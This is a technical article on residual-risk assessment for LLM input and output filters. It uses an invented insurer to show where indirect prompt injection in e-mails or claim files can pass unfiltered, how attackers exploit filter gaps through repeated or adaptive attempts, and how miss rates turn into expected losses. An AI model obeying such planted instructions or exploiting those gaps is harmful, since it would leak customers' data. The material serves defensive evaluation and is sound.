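# Residual-risk assessment for LLM guardrails: recording what filters leave and choosing the next control

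## What input and output filters do, and why some risk remains

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. Organisations build LLMs into applications that look up records, read mail and carry out tasks, and they commonly add guardrails, which are checks outside the model that inspect text and allow, change or block it. Input filters check text before it reaches the model, and output filters check the text the model returns. These guardrails prevent some harm but not all of it. Residual-risk assessment records and judges the risk that remains, so that a named person can decide whether to pay for a further control or accept that risk.

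Filters come in three main kinds. Pattern rules compare text with a fixed list or expression, such as a list of banned phrases or the format of an account number. A trained classifier is a model that scores text for a category such as abuse or prompt injection (text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions). A model acting as judge is a second LLM that returns a verdict on the text.

The choice of filter matters because each kind misses different things. FINOS's *User/App/Model Firewalling/Filtering*, guidance written for financial firms, rates pattern rules as effective for well-defined items such as e-mail addresses but less effective against subtle prompt injection, which is one reason teams use an LLM judge. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs both the prompt and the reply through a group of classifiers. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a variant in which the main model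 classifies its own output. *Persona Guardrail* compared four designs and used the same LLM-based classifier for input and output, partly because one model is easier to deploy and maintain than two. With a shared classifier, wording that fools the input check may also fool the output check.

### An invented example

Take an invented insurer. Its assistant answers staff questions from customer records, reads incoming e-mail and can send e-mail. It handles 100,000 requests a month, and 100 of them carry a hostile instruction. The filters have a miss rate of 10%, meaning that they let through 10% of hostile items, and a false-block rate of 1%, meaning that they stop 1% of harmless ones. One month then looks like this:

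| | Let through | Stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Harmless | 98,901 | 999 | 99,900 |
| Total | 98,911 | 1,089 | 100,000 |

Any of the ten hostile items in the first column may still fail as an attack, because the model may ignore the instruction or another control may stop the action. The attack success rate, a separate figure, is the share of attempts that achieve their aim against the whole system with all its controls on.

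### The path of one request

Suppose a claims handler asks the assistant which documents are missing from a claim, and tells it to e-mail the customer a list.

The handler's question goes first to the input filter, which has little else to check because the application has not yet fetched the customer's file and the model has not yet chosen an action. If the filter blocks the question, the model does not run, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges only for the check. This order is configurable, though. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes input checks that finish before the main model starts and others that run in parallel with it to save time. In parallel mode, the model may already be running when the check finishes.

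Next the application searches the customer records and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The configuration determines whether any filter checks those passages. AWS lets developers tag the user's words so that the guardrail evaluates only those and skips search results, system instructions and conversation history. A team may have good reason to do this, since claim files are long and full of personal details that would set off a filter. But claim files also contain text written by outsiders, who could plant an instruction in a claim form. This is an indirect prompt injection (one that arrives in a document, e-mail or web page), and a filter limited to the handler's words never receives it. Checking later is harder because, as FINOS points out, ordinary security tools can barely inspect documents once an application has converted them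 into embeddings, the numerical form it uses for searching.

The model now has the question, the passages and its standing instructions. It produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request for the application to do something, here to send an e-mail. The input filter has already run by then, and the output filter runs only on the final reply, so checking the tool call requires a third kind of guardrail. In OpenAI's toolkit for building such applications, tool guardrails run before and after every call to the tool they are attached to, and developers have to attach them to each tool separately.

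Last, the output filter checks the reply to the handler. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out that a filter in this position can stop a bad reply even after an attack has influenced the model. It can also work with little context. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, a November 2026 study of a filter called Jev used on both inputs and outputs, gave the output reviewer only the response, not the question that led to it.

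Some replies skip output review. In one arrangement that *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested, Jev scored each prompt for harmfulness. The arrangement blocked prompts scoring 0.90 or more, let the model answer those below 0.30 without review, and sent answers to the prompts in between for review. The researchers had 774 answers in which the model had not refused: 481 to prompts in the top band, 79 in the middle and 214 at the bottom. At those settings, the reviewer would check 79 of the 293 answers to prompts that were not blocked. This reduces calls to the filter, but a harmful answer goes unreviewed if the input check scored its prompt too low.

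Filtering is also harder when an application displays a reply word by word, because a full check needs the full reply. The team must either hold the text back until the check is done or, as FINOS describes, cancel the reply and remove it if the filter finds a problem. By then, the user may have read it.

### Threat, control, inherent risk, residual risk

A threat is a way a person, a document or a malfunction could cause harm through the system. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests describing each risk as a scenario, which might name a source, an event, a vulnerability, the assets affected and the resulting harm. In one scenario for the insurer, a fraudster sends an e-mail containing an instruction, the model treats it as a command, and the assistant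 sends a customer's file to the fraudster. A control is any measure that lowers the likelihood or impact of a threat, such as a guardrail or a limit on which records each employee can open.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for the controls in place. NIST's glossary entry for *residual risk* gives three definitions, all of which exclude controls that are only planned. The third also requires documentation, defining residual risk as what remains after risk responses "have been documented and performed".

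The term "inherent risk" has two competing uses. NIST's *Inherent Risk* takes its definition from *Enterprise Risk Management*, published by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations (COSO), which defines it as the risk to an entity when management has taken no direct or focused action to change its severity. In everyday use, it means the risk with no controls at all. Slabotsky's *Inherent Risk vs. Residual Risk Explained in 90 Seconds* recounts a conversation with clients who thought they were rating risk with no controls but had left out only some of them. Taken literally, having no controls in their scenario meant no background checks on employees and no locks on any door, and almost any risk looks high under those conditions. FAIR Institute's *A Solution for Measuring Inherent Risk* objects that no real organisation has ever been without controls, so a measurement from that baseline is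 unreliable, and so is any residual figure derived from it.

According to Slabotsky, Jack Jones, who created the FAIR model for quantifying risk, proposed a competing usage in which inherent risk is the current level with existing controls and residual risk is what remains after more are added. Jones later accepted that the definition of inherent risk as the level without controls was too well established to change.

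The difference changes what the first column of a risk register means. (A risk register records identified risks with their ratings, controls, owners and planned actions.) Suppose the insurer's column counts hostile items that reach the model or its users each month. If "inherent" means without the filters, the inherent entry is 100 and the residual entry is 10. If "inherent" means with present controls, the inherent entry for the same assistant is 10, and the residual entry is whatever the next control would leave. Quinn and colleagues largely avoid the problem by heading the column "current" risk, but they add that after the first cycle people call the same assessment inherent. A second-year register can therefore show as inherent a figure that already includes the effect of last year's filters.

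The workable definition of inherent risk, narrower than either, is the risk before counting the controls under discussion. The register should name those controls. For the insurer, they are the filters, so its estimates of inherent and residual risk both assume that staff log-ins and the mail server's spam protection are in place.

### Five reasons why some risk remains

The risk that remains after the insurer's filters has five main causes. These categories are a working classification rather than a standard, and one incident can fall under more than one of them.

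Some text travels by a path that no filter covers. OpenAI tells developers that when several agents (models that can act through tools) work in a chain, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the one that produces the final output. At the insurer, the output filter checks the reply that the claims handler sees on screen, which may only confirm that an e-mail was sent. No filter checks the e-mail itself, which leaves through the tool. The 10% miss rate applies only to items that a filter inspected, so it doesn't cover this e-mail, and on an unfiltered path the miss rate is in effect 100%.

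A filter also wrongly passes some of the items it inspects, such as the insurer's ten hostile items a month. One might be an incoming e-mail whose instruction looks like an ordinary request from a broker. If the filter produces a score, the number of misses depends partly on the threshold the team chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more hostile items but also blocks more harmless text. The insurer's figure is taken as given here, but a team needs measurements to establish a miss rate it can trust.

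A harmful answer can also look ordinary. An employee in the motor department asks about a customer and receives an accurate, polite summary that includes the customer's medical claims, which that employee has no right to see. *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, by Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, gives a similar case, along with plausible but wrong medical or financial advice and unintended discrimination. It is an opinion piece by staff of an AI governance company, and its cases are hypothetical, but the reasoning does not depend on them. A medical claims handler would be entitled to the same summary, so a filter that receives only the summary must give the same verdict for both employees and be wrong about one. Rewording the filter's policy would not help, because the filter would still not receive the user's identity. According to AWS, this can happen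 in retrieval systems when nobody removes sensitive data before the documents are stored. The application can then retrieve that data and pass it to an unauthorised user as part of a normal response.

A filter may also be off, misconfigured or out of date without its owners knowing. In Redpanda's data platform, a team attaches a guardrail by setting a field on the model provider, and a guardrail with only input policies does not evaluate responses. Suppose the insurer switches to a new provider on such a platform and nobody sets the field. The design documents still show a filter and the register still shows 10%, but every item goes through. Going out of date is a slower failure and harder to notice. For example, if the insurer changes the format of its policy numbers, the rule that caught them in outgoing text stops matching. With an uncovered path, by contrast, the filter is working as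 intended. This difference helps the team decide later whether it needs a new control or only a repair.

Finally, the filter can introduce risk of its own, most often by blocking harmless requests. The insurer's filters stop 999 harmless requests a month and 90 hostile ones, so only about one in twelve blocked requests is hostile. Most of the 999 false blocks cause a few minutes' annoyance. But one may be a customer's e-mail reporting that someone is impersonating her, which a filter could easily misclassify as an attack because it quotes the fraudster's message.

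Logs are another source of remaining risk. FINOS calls detailed logging of queries, responses and filter actions essential for spotting attacks, but at an insurer those logs will contain customer data. Even a filter meant to remove such data can leave it behind. In Pydantic's guardrail software, several checks can run in sequence, and the cleaned version of a prompt replaces the original in the message history only if the whole sequence finishes, so the original stays if a later check blocks the request. Putting the cleaning step last solves that, but then the earlier checks receive the uncleaned text.

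The remaining form is failing open, which means that traffic continues without the filter when it breaks. (Failing closed means that traffic stops.) The choice between them is not always obvious in software. OpenAI's guardrails library has a dedicated setting that raises an exception when a guardrail fails to execute, separate from its handling of actual violations, and Microsoft advises developers to check that the filter result contains no error object. If the insurer's filter service times out for an hour and the assistant carries on, about 139 requests go through unchecked at average traffic. On average, 0.14 of them would be hostile, which is small compared with the usual ten a month. The number may no longer be small if an attacker can cause the timeout or notices it.

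### Whether a better filter could close the gap

Of these five, the missed item is the one people are likely to answer with "buy a better filter", but a mathematical result from November 2026 limits how far that can help. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) ask when a guard can be exact, meaning that it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Either half is easy alone, since a guard can simply block everything or pass everything.

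In their model, a policy is a set of forbidden strings, and a guard is a computable function that takes a prompt and an output and returns "block" or "pass". Assuming the language model can produce any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a given string is forbidden.

If an algorithm can decide whether any given string is forbidden, it can serve as an exact guard. Conversely, an exact guard provides such an algorithm. Because the model can produce every string, a search through all prompts and random choices will eventually find a combination that produces the string in question, and the guard's verdict on that combination shows whether the string is forbidden. If the policy is undecidable, every guard must be wrong on infinitely many strings, because an engineer could correct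 a finite number of errors with a lookup table and get an exact guard.

A filter can enforce a list of banned phrases perfectly because checking for them is decidable. A policy against every program that would perform a harmful action when run is undecidable, for the same reason that no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will ever stop. Many rules that matter to an insurer fall into neither category. For example, "No reply may mislead a customer" concerns a reply's effect on its reader. The proof about effects by Amer and colleagues assumes an idealised reader who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and they state that it is not a theorem about persuasion. They also say that several of their individual results are close to known ones, and the paper is a first preprint.

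Their main caution is that the theorem does not measure how often errors occur. It is about the number of strings, and even infinitely many strings can be vanishingly rare in use. They show that for any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some guard blocks everything forbidden and stops permitted outputs less often than that rate. Real systems also usually cap the length of a reply, which makes the set of possible forbidden replies finite. An exact guard then exists in principle, although for an undecidable policy no general procedure produces one from the length limit. The theorem therefore does not explain the insurer's 10% or rule out a figure of 1%.

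A filter with a low average error can still leave risk, because attackers choose their inputs. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss. Let α be the probability that a given use comes from an adversary, σ the probability that the adversary then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the minimum loss that follows. The expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however well the filter performs on ordinary traffic. The theorem does not give values for α, σ or λ.

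It also does not address the other causes of residual risk, because its general form assumes that the guard receives every output, that the guard is running, and that a string is forbidden or permitted regardless of who reads it. The e-mail sent through the tool violates the first assumption, and the motor department's medical summary violates the third.

The paper's practical advice for teams writing requirements is to replace "the system must never output X", where X depends on meaning or effect, with a tolerated error rate under a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. The insurer's 10% will be such a rate only when someone can say which items and which attackers it is based on.

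## Measuring what the filters miss

A miss rate depends on the test items as much as on the filter. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) ran several prompt-injection filters on two public test sets. A classifier from ProtectAI missed 88% of the attacks in BIPIA, which are embedded in outside content, and 55% of those in Deepset, which come directly from the user. The insurer worries most about incoming e-mail, so the 88% is more relevant to it than the 55%.

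### Rates and their denominators

If attacks became more common, the insurer's miss rate and false-block rate would stay the same, but the share of its blocks that are correct would rise from about 8%. If 1,000 of the 100,000 requests were hostile, the same filters would stop 900 of them and block 990 harmless ones, so 48% of blocks would be correct. A change in this share may therefore only mean that the traffic changed.

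Overall accuracy is even less useful. The insurer's filters classify 99.0% of requests correctly, but a filter that let everything through would be correct on 99.9%.

The miss rate and the false-block rate belong together, both measured at the threshold the team will use. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), a paper on Meta's open-source guardrail system, compares two versions of a small classifier called PromptGuard on a private English test. Their AUC scores (the chance that a classifier scores a random hostile item above a random harmless one) were nearly equal, at 0.987 for the old version and 0.98 for the new. But when each version was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the old one caught 21.2% of attacks and the new one caught 97.5%. The insurer also runs at 1% false blocks, so choosing by AUC would have slightly favored the old version, which missed nearly four in five attacks on this test.

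If the model ignored eight of the ten hostile items that pass the filters, but the other two led it to e-mail a customer's file outside the company, the attack success rate would be 2%. To measure this rate, the team has to run the whole assistant, with its tools connected to a test mailbox, and check whether the e-mail went out. Testing the filter alone gives only the miss rate.

Live traffic is a poor source for either figure. Staff can review all 1,089 blocked requests in a month and count the false blocks. But the misses are among the 98,911 requests that passed, at a rate of about one in 9,900. A reviewer who read 1,000 passed requests at random each month would expect to find one hostile item in ten months. So the team has to build a test set of items it already knows to be hostile, and then ask how far it can trust a set of practical size.

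### What a small test can support

Suppose testers make 50 attempts against the insurer's assistant and none succeeds. The observed rate is 0%, but a system with a real weakness can withstand 50 attempts by luck. If the true success rate is p, the chance that all 50 fail is (1 − p)^50. That chance falls to 5% when p is 5.8%, so the 95% upper bound is just under 6%. The bound is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of attempts, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it applies only when no attempt succeeds.

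The bound means that a true rate above 6% would produce such a clean result less than one time in twenty, not that 6% is likely. When a later calculation needs a single number, a common choice is Laplace's estimate, (s + 1)/(n + 2) for s successes in n trials. Here it gives 1/52, or 1.9%. It treats every rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely before the test, which is pessimistic for a system with working filters. A team that has to show a limit should use the bound, and one estimating an average can use Laplace's estimate.

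Under the rule of three, stronger claims require more attempts. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% takes 300 attempts with no success, and supporting a claim that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000.

The plausible range for the miss rate is also wide when a test does find misses. If the insurer's 10% came from 20 misses in 200 hostile items, the 95% interval runs from roughly 6% to 15%, so the filters may be letting through between six and fifteen hostile items a month. Halving the width of that interval takes about four times as many test items. For harmless requests, 10 false blocks in 1,000 tests give an interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%, or 480 to 1,830 wrongly blocked requests a month at the insurer's volume.

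All these figures assume that the test items are drawn independently from the kind of traffic the filter will process. If 200 test e-mails are made by rewording ten originals, they contain much less information than 200 separate e-mails, and the formulas will give an interval that is too narrow.

### Certifying a filter to a stated limit

Jawad and colleagues turn this kind of bound into a procedure for choosing a filter. They study LLM judges, which often return only "block" or "allow". Without a score, there is no threshold to adjust, so they adjust the judge's system prompt, which specifies what to block. They first set a maximum miss rate, α, and an acceptable probability, δ, that the guarantee is false.

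The simpler version, CPS, splits the labelled examples into three separate groups. An automatic prompt writer uses the first group to produce candidate prompts, 20 in the experiments. CPS then tests each candidate on the second group and calculates an upper bound on its miss rate. It certifies the candidates whose bound is at or below α and, from those, picks the one that passes the most harmless items. The third group is used only for a final check.

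The bound is the standard Clopper–Pearson bound from 1934. For k misses among m hostile items and an error allowance β, it is the 1 − β quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and m − k. This is the miss rate at which the probability of seeing k or fewer misses would be only β. With no misses, the bound reduces to 1 − β^(1/m), the calculation behind the rule of three.

With twenty candidates, one may look safe by luck. CPS therefore divides the error allowance by the number of candidates, which raises the amount of data needed. If the limit and the error allowance are both 10%, a candidate with no misses needs 22 hostile examples to pass when it is the only one, and 51 when it is one of twenty.

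CPS fails if none of its candidates is good enough. The second version, CRISP, keeps rewriting prompts based on their results, loosening those that block too much and tightening those that miss too much. But prompts rewritten repeatedly against the same examples can fit those examples and little else. CRISP reduces this risk by limiting the information the search gets from the certification group. A candidate must first look safe on the training examples. If the certification examples then support the training result, the search receives only the training figure. Otherwise, it receives a rounded figure. The search stops when its budget for such checks runs out.

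In twelve prompt-injection settings, made up of two judges, two test sets and three limits, CRISP certified a prompt every time, while CPS certified none in four of them. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the final test, but the prompts also blocked harmless traffic. With OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as the judge and a 10% limit on BIPIA, CRISP's prompt missed 2% of attacks but passed only 58% of harmless items. With a 30% limit, it missed 20% of attacks and passed 86% of harmless items. With a newer judge, gpt-5.4-mini, 78% of harmless items passed at the 10% limit. At the insurer's volume, even that rate would mean blocking about 22,000 harmless requests a month, compared with 999 now.

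The guarantee depends on conditions that a team can only partly check. The certification examples must be drawn independently from the same mix as later traffic, and a change in the attacks, the users or the judge model can invalidate the result. The judge must also always give the same verdict on the same text. The guarantee covers only one attempt per attack, so it does not apply to an attacker who keeps trying.

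### Repeated attempts

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 10% per attempt, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65%. An outsider who can send the insurer one e-mail can usually send ten, so the single-attempt figure may be the wrong one to plan on.

Attempts often aren't independent, though, which can make repeated attempts less or more likely to succeed than independence would imply. A filter that always returns the same result for the same text will stop the tenth copy of an e-mail if it stopped the first. Some targets are also much harder than others, so most extra attempts are wasted on the hard ones. But an attacker who learns from each refusal becomes more likely to succeed with each attempt. Lockouts and alerts reduce the number of attempts.

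The formula's predictions can differ widely from measured results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks on an Anthropic model from late 2025: 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but its prediction of 99% for a hundred is far too high.

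Jawad and colleagues found a larger gap when they let an attacker send up to 100 variants of each item. If the attempts were independent, CRISP's strict prompt, with its 2% miss rate, would have failed on 87% of items after 100 variants. It failed on at most 7%. Prompts from two ordinary optimisers, which had missed 33% and 37% of single attempts, failed on 80% of items, one after 100 queries and the other after 40. A filter with a low miss rate may have a few weak spots or may be slightly weak everywhere, and only a test with repeated attempts can show which. The team should base the number of attempts on how many an attacker could realistically make before someone at the insurer noticed.

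### Two filters in a row

Adding a second filter raises the same question of independence. An item gets past both filters if the first misses it and the second then misses it too:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

A second filter's miss rate when tested alone does not determine how many hostile items will get past both filters. Suppose the insurer adds a filter that also misses 10% of hostile items when tested alone. If its misses are independent of the first filter's, 1% of hostile items get past both, or one a month. If it misses half of what the first filter lets through, 5% get past both, or five a month.

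The worse figure is likely, because both filters catch obvious attacks more easily than subtle ones, and filters trained on similar data tend to have similar gaps. *Persona Guardrail* is the clearest case, since it uses a single classifier at both ends.

To find the second filter's conditional miss rate, the team can run it on the items that the first filter missed. But a test set of 200 leaves only about 20 such items. If the second filter misses 10 of them, the interval for that rate runs from 27% to 73%. The team can measure the combined miss rate more directly by counting the items that got past both filters. Here that is 10 of 200, or 5%, with an interval of about 2% to 9%.

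*LlamaFirewall* tested two layers, alone and together, on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 agent tasks with matching attacks. The newer PromptGuard scanned text from users and tools. AlignmentCheck used a large model to compare what an agent was doing with what its user had asked for.

| Layers on | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard | 7.5% | 47.0% |
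| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Of the attacks that succeeded without a filter, PromptGuard missed 43% and AlignmentCheck missed 16%. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss 7%, for an attack success rate of 1.2%. The measured rate was 1.75%, about 40% higher, because AlignmentCheck missed 23% of the attacks that PromptGuard had already missed. Their misses therefore overlapped, even though PromptGuard checked incoming text and AlignmentCheck checked the agent's behaviour. The two together still stopped far more attacks than PromptGuard alone, but agents using both completed about a tenth fewer tasks than unprotected agents.

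This result probably overstates the filters' protection somewhat. The researchers replayed recorded conversations from ten models, all containing one type of attack, and counted an attack as stopped if either layer flagged the conversation at any point, even after the harmful step. Because the attacks were recorded, no one could change them after seeing what the filters caught.

### Attackers who adapt

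That last limitation applies to every fixed test set. If hostile e-mails come in ten equally common kinds, and the insurer's filter always stops nine of them and never stops the tenth, a fixed test gives a miss rate of 10%. An attacker who discovers the tenth kind will send nothing else, so the miss rate for that attacker is 100%, even though the filter hasn't changed since the test.

Public test sets are also weak because developers train and tune against them. Anthropic says its models have reached the ceiling on most public prompt-injection benchmarks and warns that fixed collections of known attacks can create a false sense of security. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports the same saturation on commonly used robustness tests and describes a model trained to find new weaknesses automatically.

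An adaptive test, in which the attacker changes its approach after seeing what the system does, can overstate the danger. Anthropic points out that the attackers in its own adaptive tests can optimise directly against the test scenarios and try each one many times, while real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up and risk detection with every attempt. For the insurer, a fixed test is likely to understate the risk and an adaptive one to overstate it. Neither gives a strict limit, since a patient attacker with inside knowledge could do better than the testers.

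### Developers' figures from 2026

The most detailed figures come from the system card (the test report a developer publishes with a model) that Anthropic issued for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. It covers indirect prompt injection in three settings. These are the results with the model's extended reasoning turned on:

| Setting | Attempts | Added filters off | Added filters on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
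| Computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 129 scenarios |

The attackers also differed. For coding and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan that combines search, machine learning and human advice. In the coding test, Anthropic tried attacks on Opus 5 that Shade had developed against earlier models. In the computer-use test, Shade optimised its attacks directly against the test cases. Professional testers wrote the browser attacks. The filters in the first two rows were probes, which inspect the results of the model's tool calls before the model acts on them. The browser row adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

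An overall success rate doesn't show how the successes are spread across scenarios. In computer use, 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), and all 15 were in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. If every scenario had carried the same 0.54% chance per attempt, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine of the fourteen. The average therefore understates the risk to a company whose use of the model resembles the scenario that broke.

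The same figures give a rough conditional miss rate for the probes, with the model's own resistance as the first layer. In coding, the probes missed about a third of the attacks that would have worked on Opus 5. In computer use they missed nearly half, though that figure compares only 15 successes without the probes to 7 with them. For the older Opus 4.8, the probes missed 30% in coding and 72% in computer use. A filter that does well in one setting can do much worse in another, and the table does not cover the insurer's setting, a mailbox joined to customer records.

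The observed rate of zero for browsers also leaves room for a true rate above zero. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.23% for 1,290 attempts, but the ten attempts in each scenario are not independent. Counting the 129 scenarios instead is safer and gives an upper bound of 2.3%. Anthropic describes its two browser filters as failing independently because one acts on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions. The browser results don't test that claim because they compare both filters on with both off. The overlap between Meta's two layers is a reason to test it.

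Earlier figures show how quickly such results go out of date. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, reported that a single attack attempt in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had broken through in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Comparisons between developers need more care. On a fixed benchmark of 28 scenarios, built by Gray Swan with government institutes and several developers, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Anthropic ran its own models without added safeguards and reached the others through their public services, which may have had some. Gray Swan later published an independent tracker with newer models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*,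 attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The choice of model can therefore matter more than the choice of filter.

Some figures are hard to place on any such scale. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, relays OpenAI's October figures of 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect. The second figure leaves 2.87%, which is comparable to the 2.0% for Opus 5 only if the attacks, the number of attempts and the active filters were alike. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards in its field work, and recommends shared benchmarks along with false-block rates on harmless prompts. False-block rates would help buyers of any filter, since a filter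 can easily reach a low attack success rate by blocking a great deal.

### Turning tests into a plan

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for testing safeguards against misuse. It accompanies a longer paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, and a template of questions. It is written for companies that build the most capable models and focuses on users who want harmful help. The insurer's main attacker is instead an outsider who writes to the company, but the same steps apply.

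The first step is to state what the safeguards must achieve, against whom and under what assumptions. "The filters must block prompt injection" is too vague to test. The insurer could write that a person who has no account and can send up to ten e-mails must not be able to make the assistant send out a customer's record.

The second step is to list the safeguards. The AI Security Institute divides these into safeguards that stop harmful behaviour by someone who has access, those that deny access, and those that keep the others effective over time. At the insurer, these would be the filters, the staff log-ins and the routine for updating pattern rules. If the third group is empty, filters can go out of date unnoticed, as the insurer's rule for policy numbers did.

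The third part is the evidence, which can include attacks by testers, fixed test sets and automated attacks. The Institute wants outsiders either to gather some of it or to review what the developer gathered. At this stage, a team has to decide what to test besides injection. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026), based on work with an assistant for clinical research software, lists six risk categories: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability when something changes, and deliberate misuse. Each category has its own tests, and each test belongs to a layer of the system, such as the guardrails, the part that assembles prompts and retrieves documents, or the surrounding application.

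Several of these tests measure risks that a miss rate leaves out. For privacy, Zhou suggests adding invented people to the records and checking whether their details appear where they shouldn't. The insurer could add an invented customer with a medical claim, then ask about her from an account in the motor department. Any medical detail in the reply is a failure. A separate test checks whether the logs mask the same details. To test for factual errors, experts write questions with known answers. To test for bias, testers change only one personal attribute in a request and compare the replies.

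The fourth step is to plan for retesting. Zhou recommends a frozen set of important cases and past failures, which the team reruns whenever the model version, the prompt templates, the retrieval ranking or a large part of the document collection changes. When testers find a new way past the filters, they add it to the set. Rerunning the set helps the team notice when an old weakness has returned, but it is a poor way to estimate a miss rate, because the team chose the cases for having failed before and has since repaired the system against them. To keep its 10% figure up to date, the insurer needs a second set of fresh hostile items that nobody uses for tuning.

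In the fifth step, the team decides whether the evidence and the retesting plan are enough to meet the requirement, and asks outsiders to criticise the reasoning. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues extend this step for a developer by estimating how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards and using that estimate in a model of the resulting risk.

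If the insurer requires a miss rate of at most 5%, the filter fails with 20 misses in 200, because even the bottom of the interval is above 6%. If the insurer requires at most 10%, the interval of 6% to 15% is too wide to show whether the filter passes, and the team can test more items. But if the true rate is exactly 10%, more testing will only confirm that, and the insurer will have to improve the filter or change the requirement.

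## Turning a miss rate into a level of risk

A 10% miss rate can be a nuisance at one company and ruinous at another, depending on how many hostile items arrive, how often a missed one leads to harm, and how severe that harm is. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk the same way in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiplying how often a chain of events begins by the probability that it runs to the end and by the size of the resulting harm.

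### From missed items to a yearly loss

For the insurer, take the disclosure of a customer's file to an outsider:

| Step | Figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile items that arrive | 100 a month | 1,200 a year |
| Share the filters miss | 10% | 120 a year |
| Missed items that lead to a disclosure | 1 in 20 | 6 a year |
| Average cost of a disclosure | $50,000 | $300,000 a year |

The last figure is the expected loss, which is the yearly frequency of a harmful event multiplied by its average cost. The 10% multiplied by the one in 20 gives an attack success rate of 0.5%. This replaces the earlier 2%, which was only an example to show how the rate works.

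Staff can estimate the number of hostile items sent each month by dividing the 90 that the filters stop by 0.9, the share the filters catch. If attackers made twice as many attempts, the expected loss would double to $600,000 with no change in the filters.

The insurer's test of 200 hostile items gave a range of about 6.2% to 15% for the miss rate, so the expected loss is about $190,000 to $450,000 a year.

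That range reflects doubt about only one of the four figures. Suppose the team got the one-in-20 figure by running the 20 missed test items through the whole assistant and seeing one disclosure. The 95% interval for one disclosure in 20 items is about 0.1% to 25%. With the other figures held fixed, the expected loss could be anywhere from about $8,000 to $1.5 million. Testing the filters on more items would barely narrow this range. The team would learn more by collecting items that get past the filters and checking what the assistant does with them.

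An expected loss is also an average over many years, and the loss in a single year can be quite different. If disclosures happen independently at an average of six a year, about one year in twelve will have ten or more. Uneven costs make yearly losses vary even more. Suppose 19 disclosures in 20 cost $10,000 and the other costs $810,000, so the average is still $50,000. About three years in four would have no expensive disclosure and a loss of around $60,000. In the remaining years, the loss would exceed $800,000. For this reason, Murray and colleagues aim for statements of the form "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages", which a team can read off a simulated loss curve.

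### Scores from 1 to 5

Many teams never calculate a loss. They score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiply the two scores, and read a priority off a coloured grid called a risk matrix. The insurer might use these bands:

| Score | Likelihood (events a year) | Impact (cost of each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1 | Under $1,000 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1 | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | $10,000 to $100,000 |
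| 4 | 10 to 100 | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 5 | Over 100 | Over $1 million |

Six disclosures a year at $50,000 each score 3 × 3 = 9. Suppose the assistant also tells staff twelve times a year that a policy covers something it excludes, and each mistake costs $12,000 to settle. That scores 4 × 3 = 12, so the matrix ranks the wrong advice above the disclosures. But the wrong advice has an expected loss of $144,000 a year, less than half the $300,000 expected from the disclosures.

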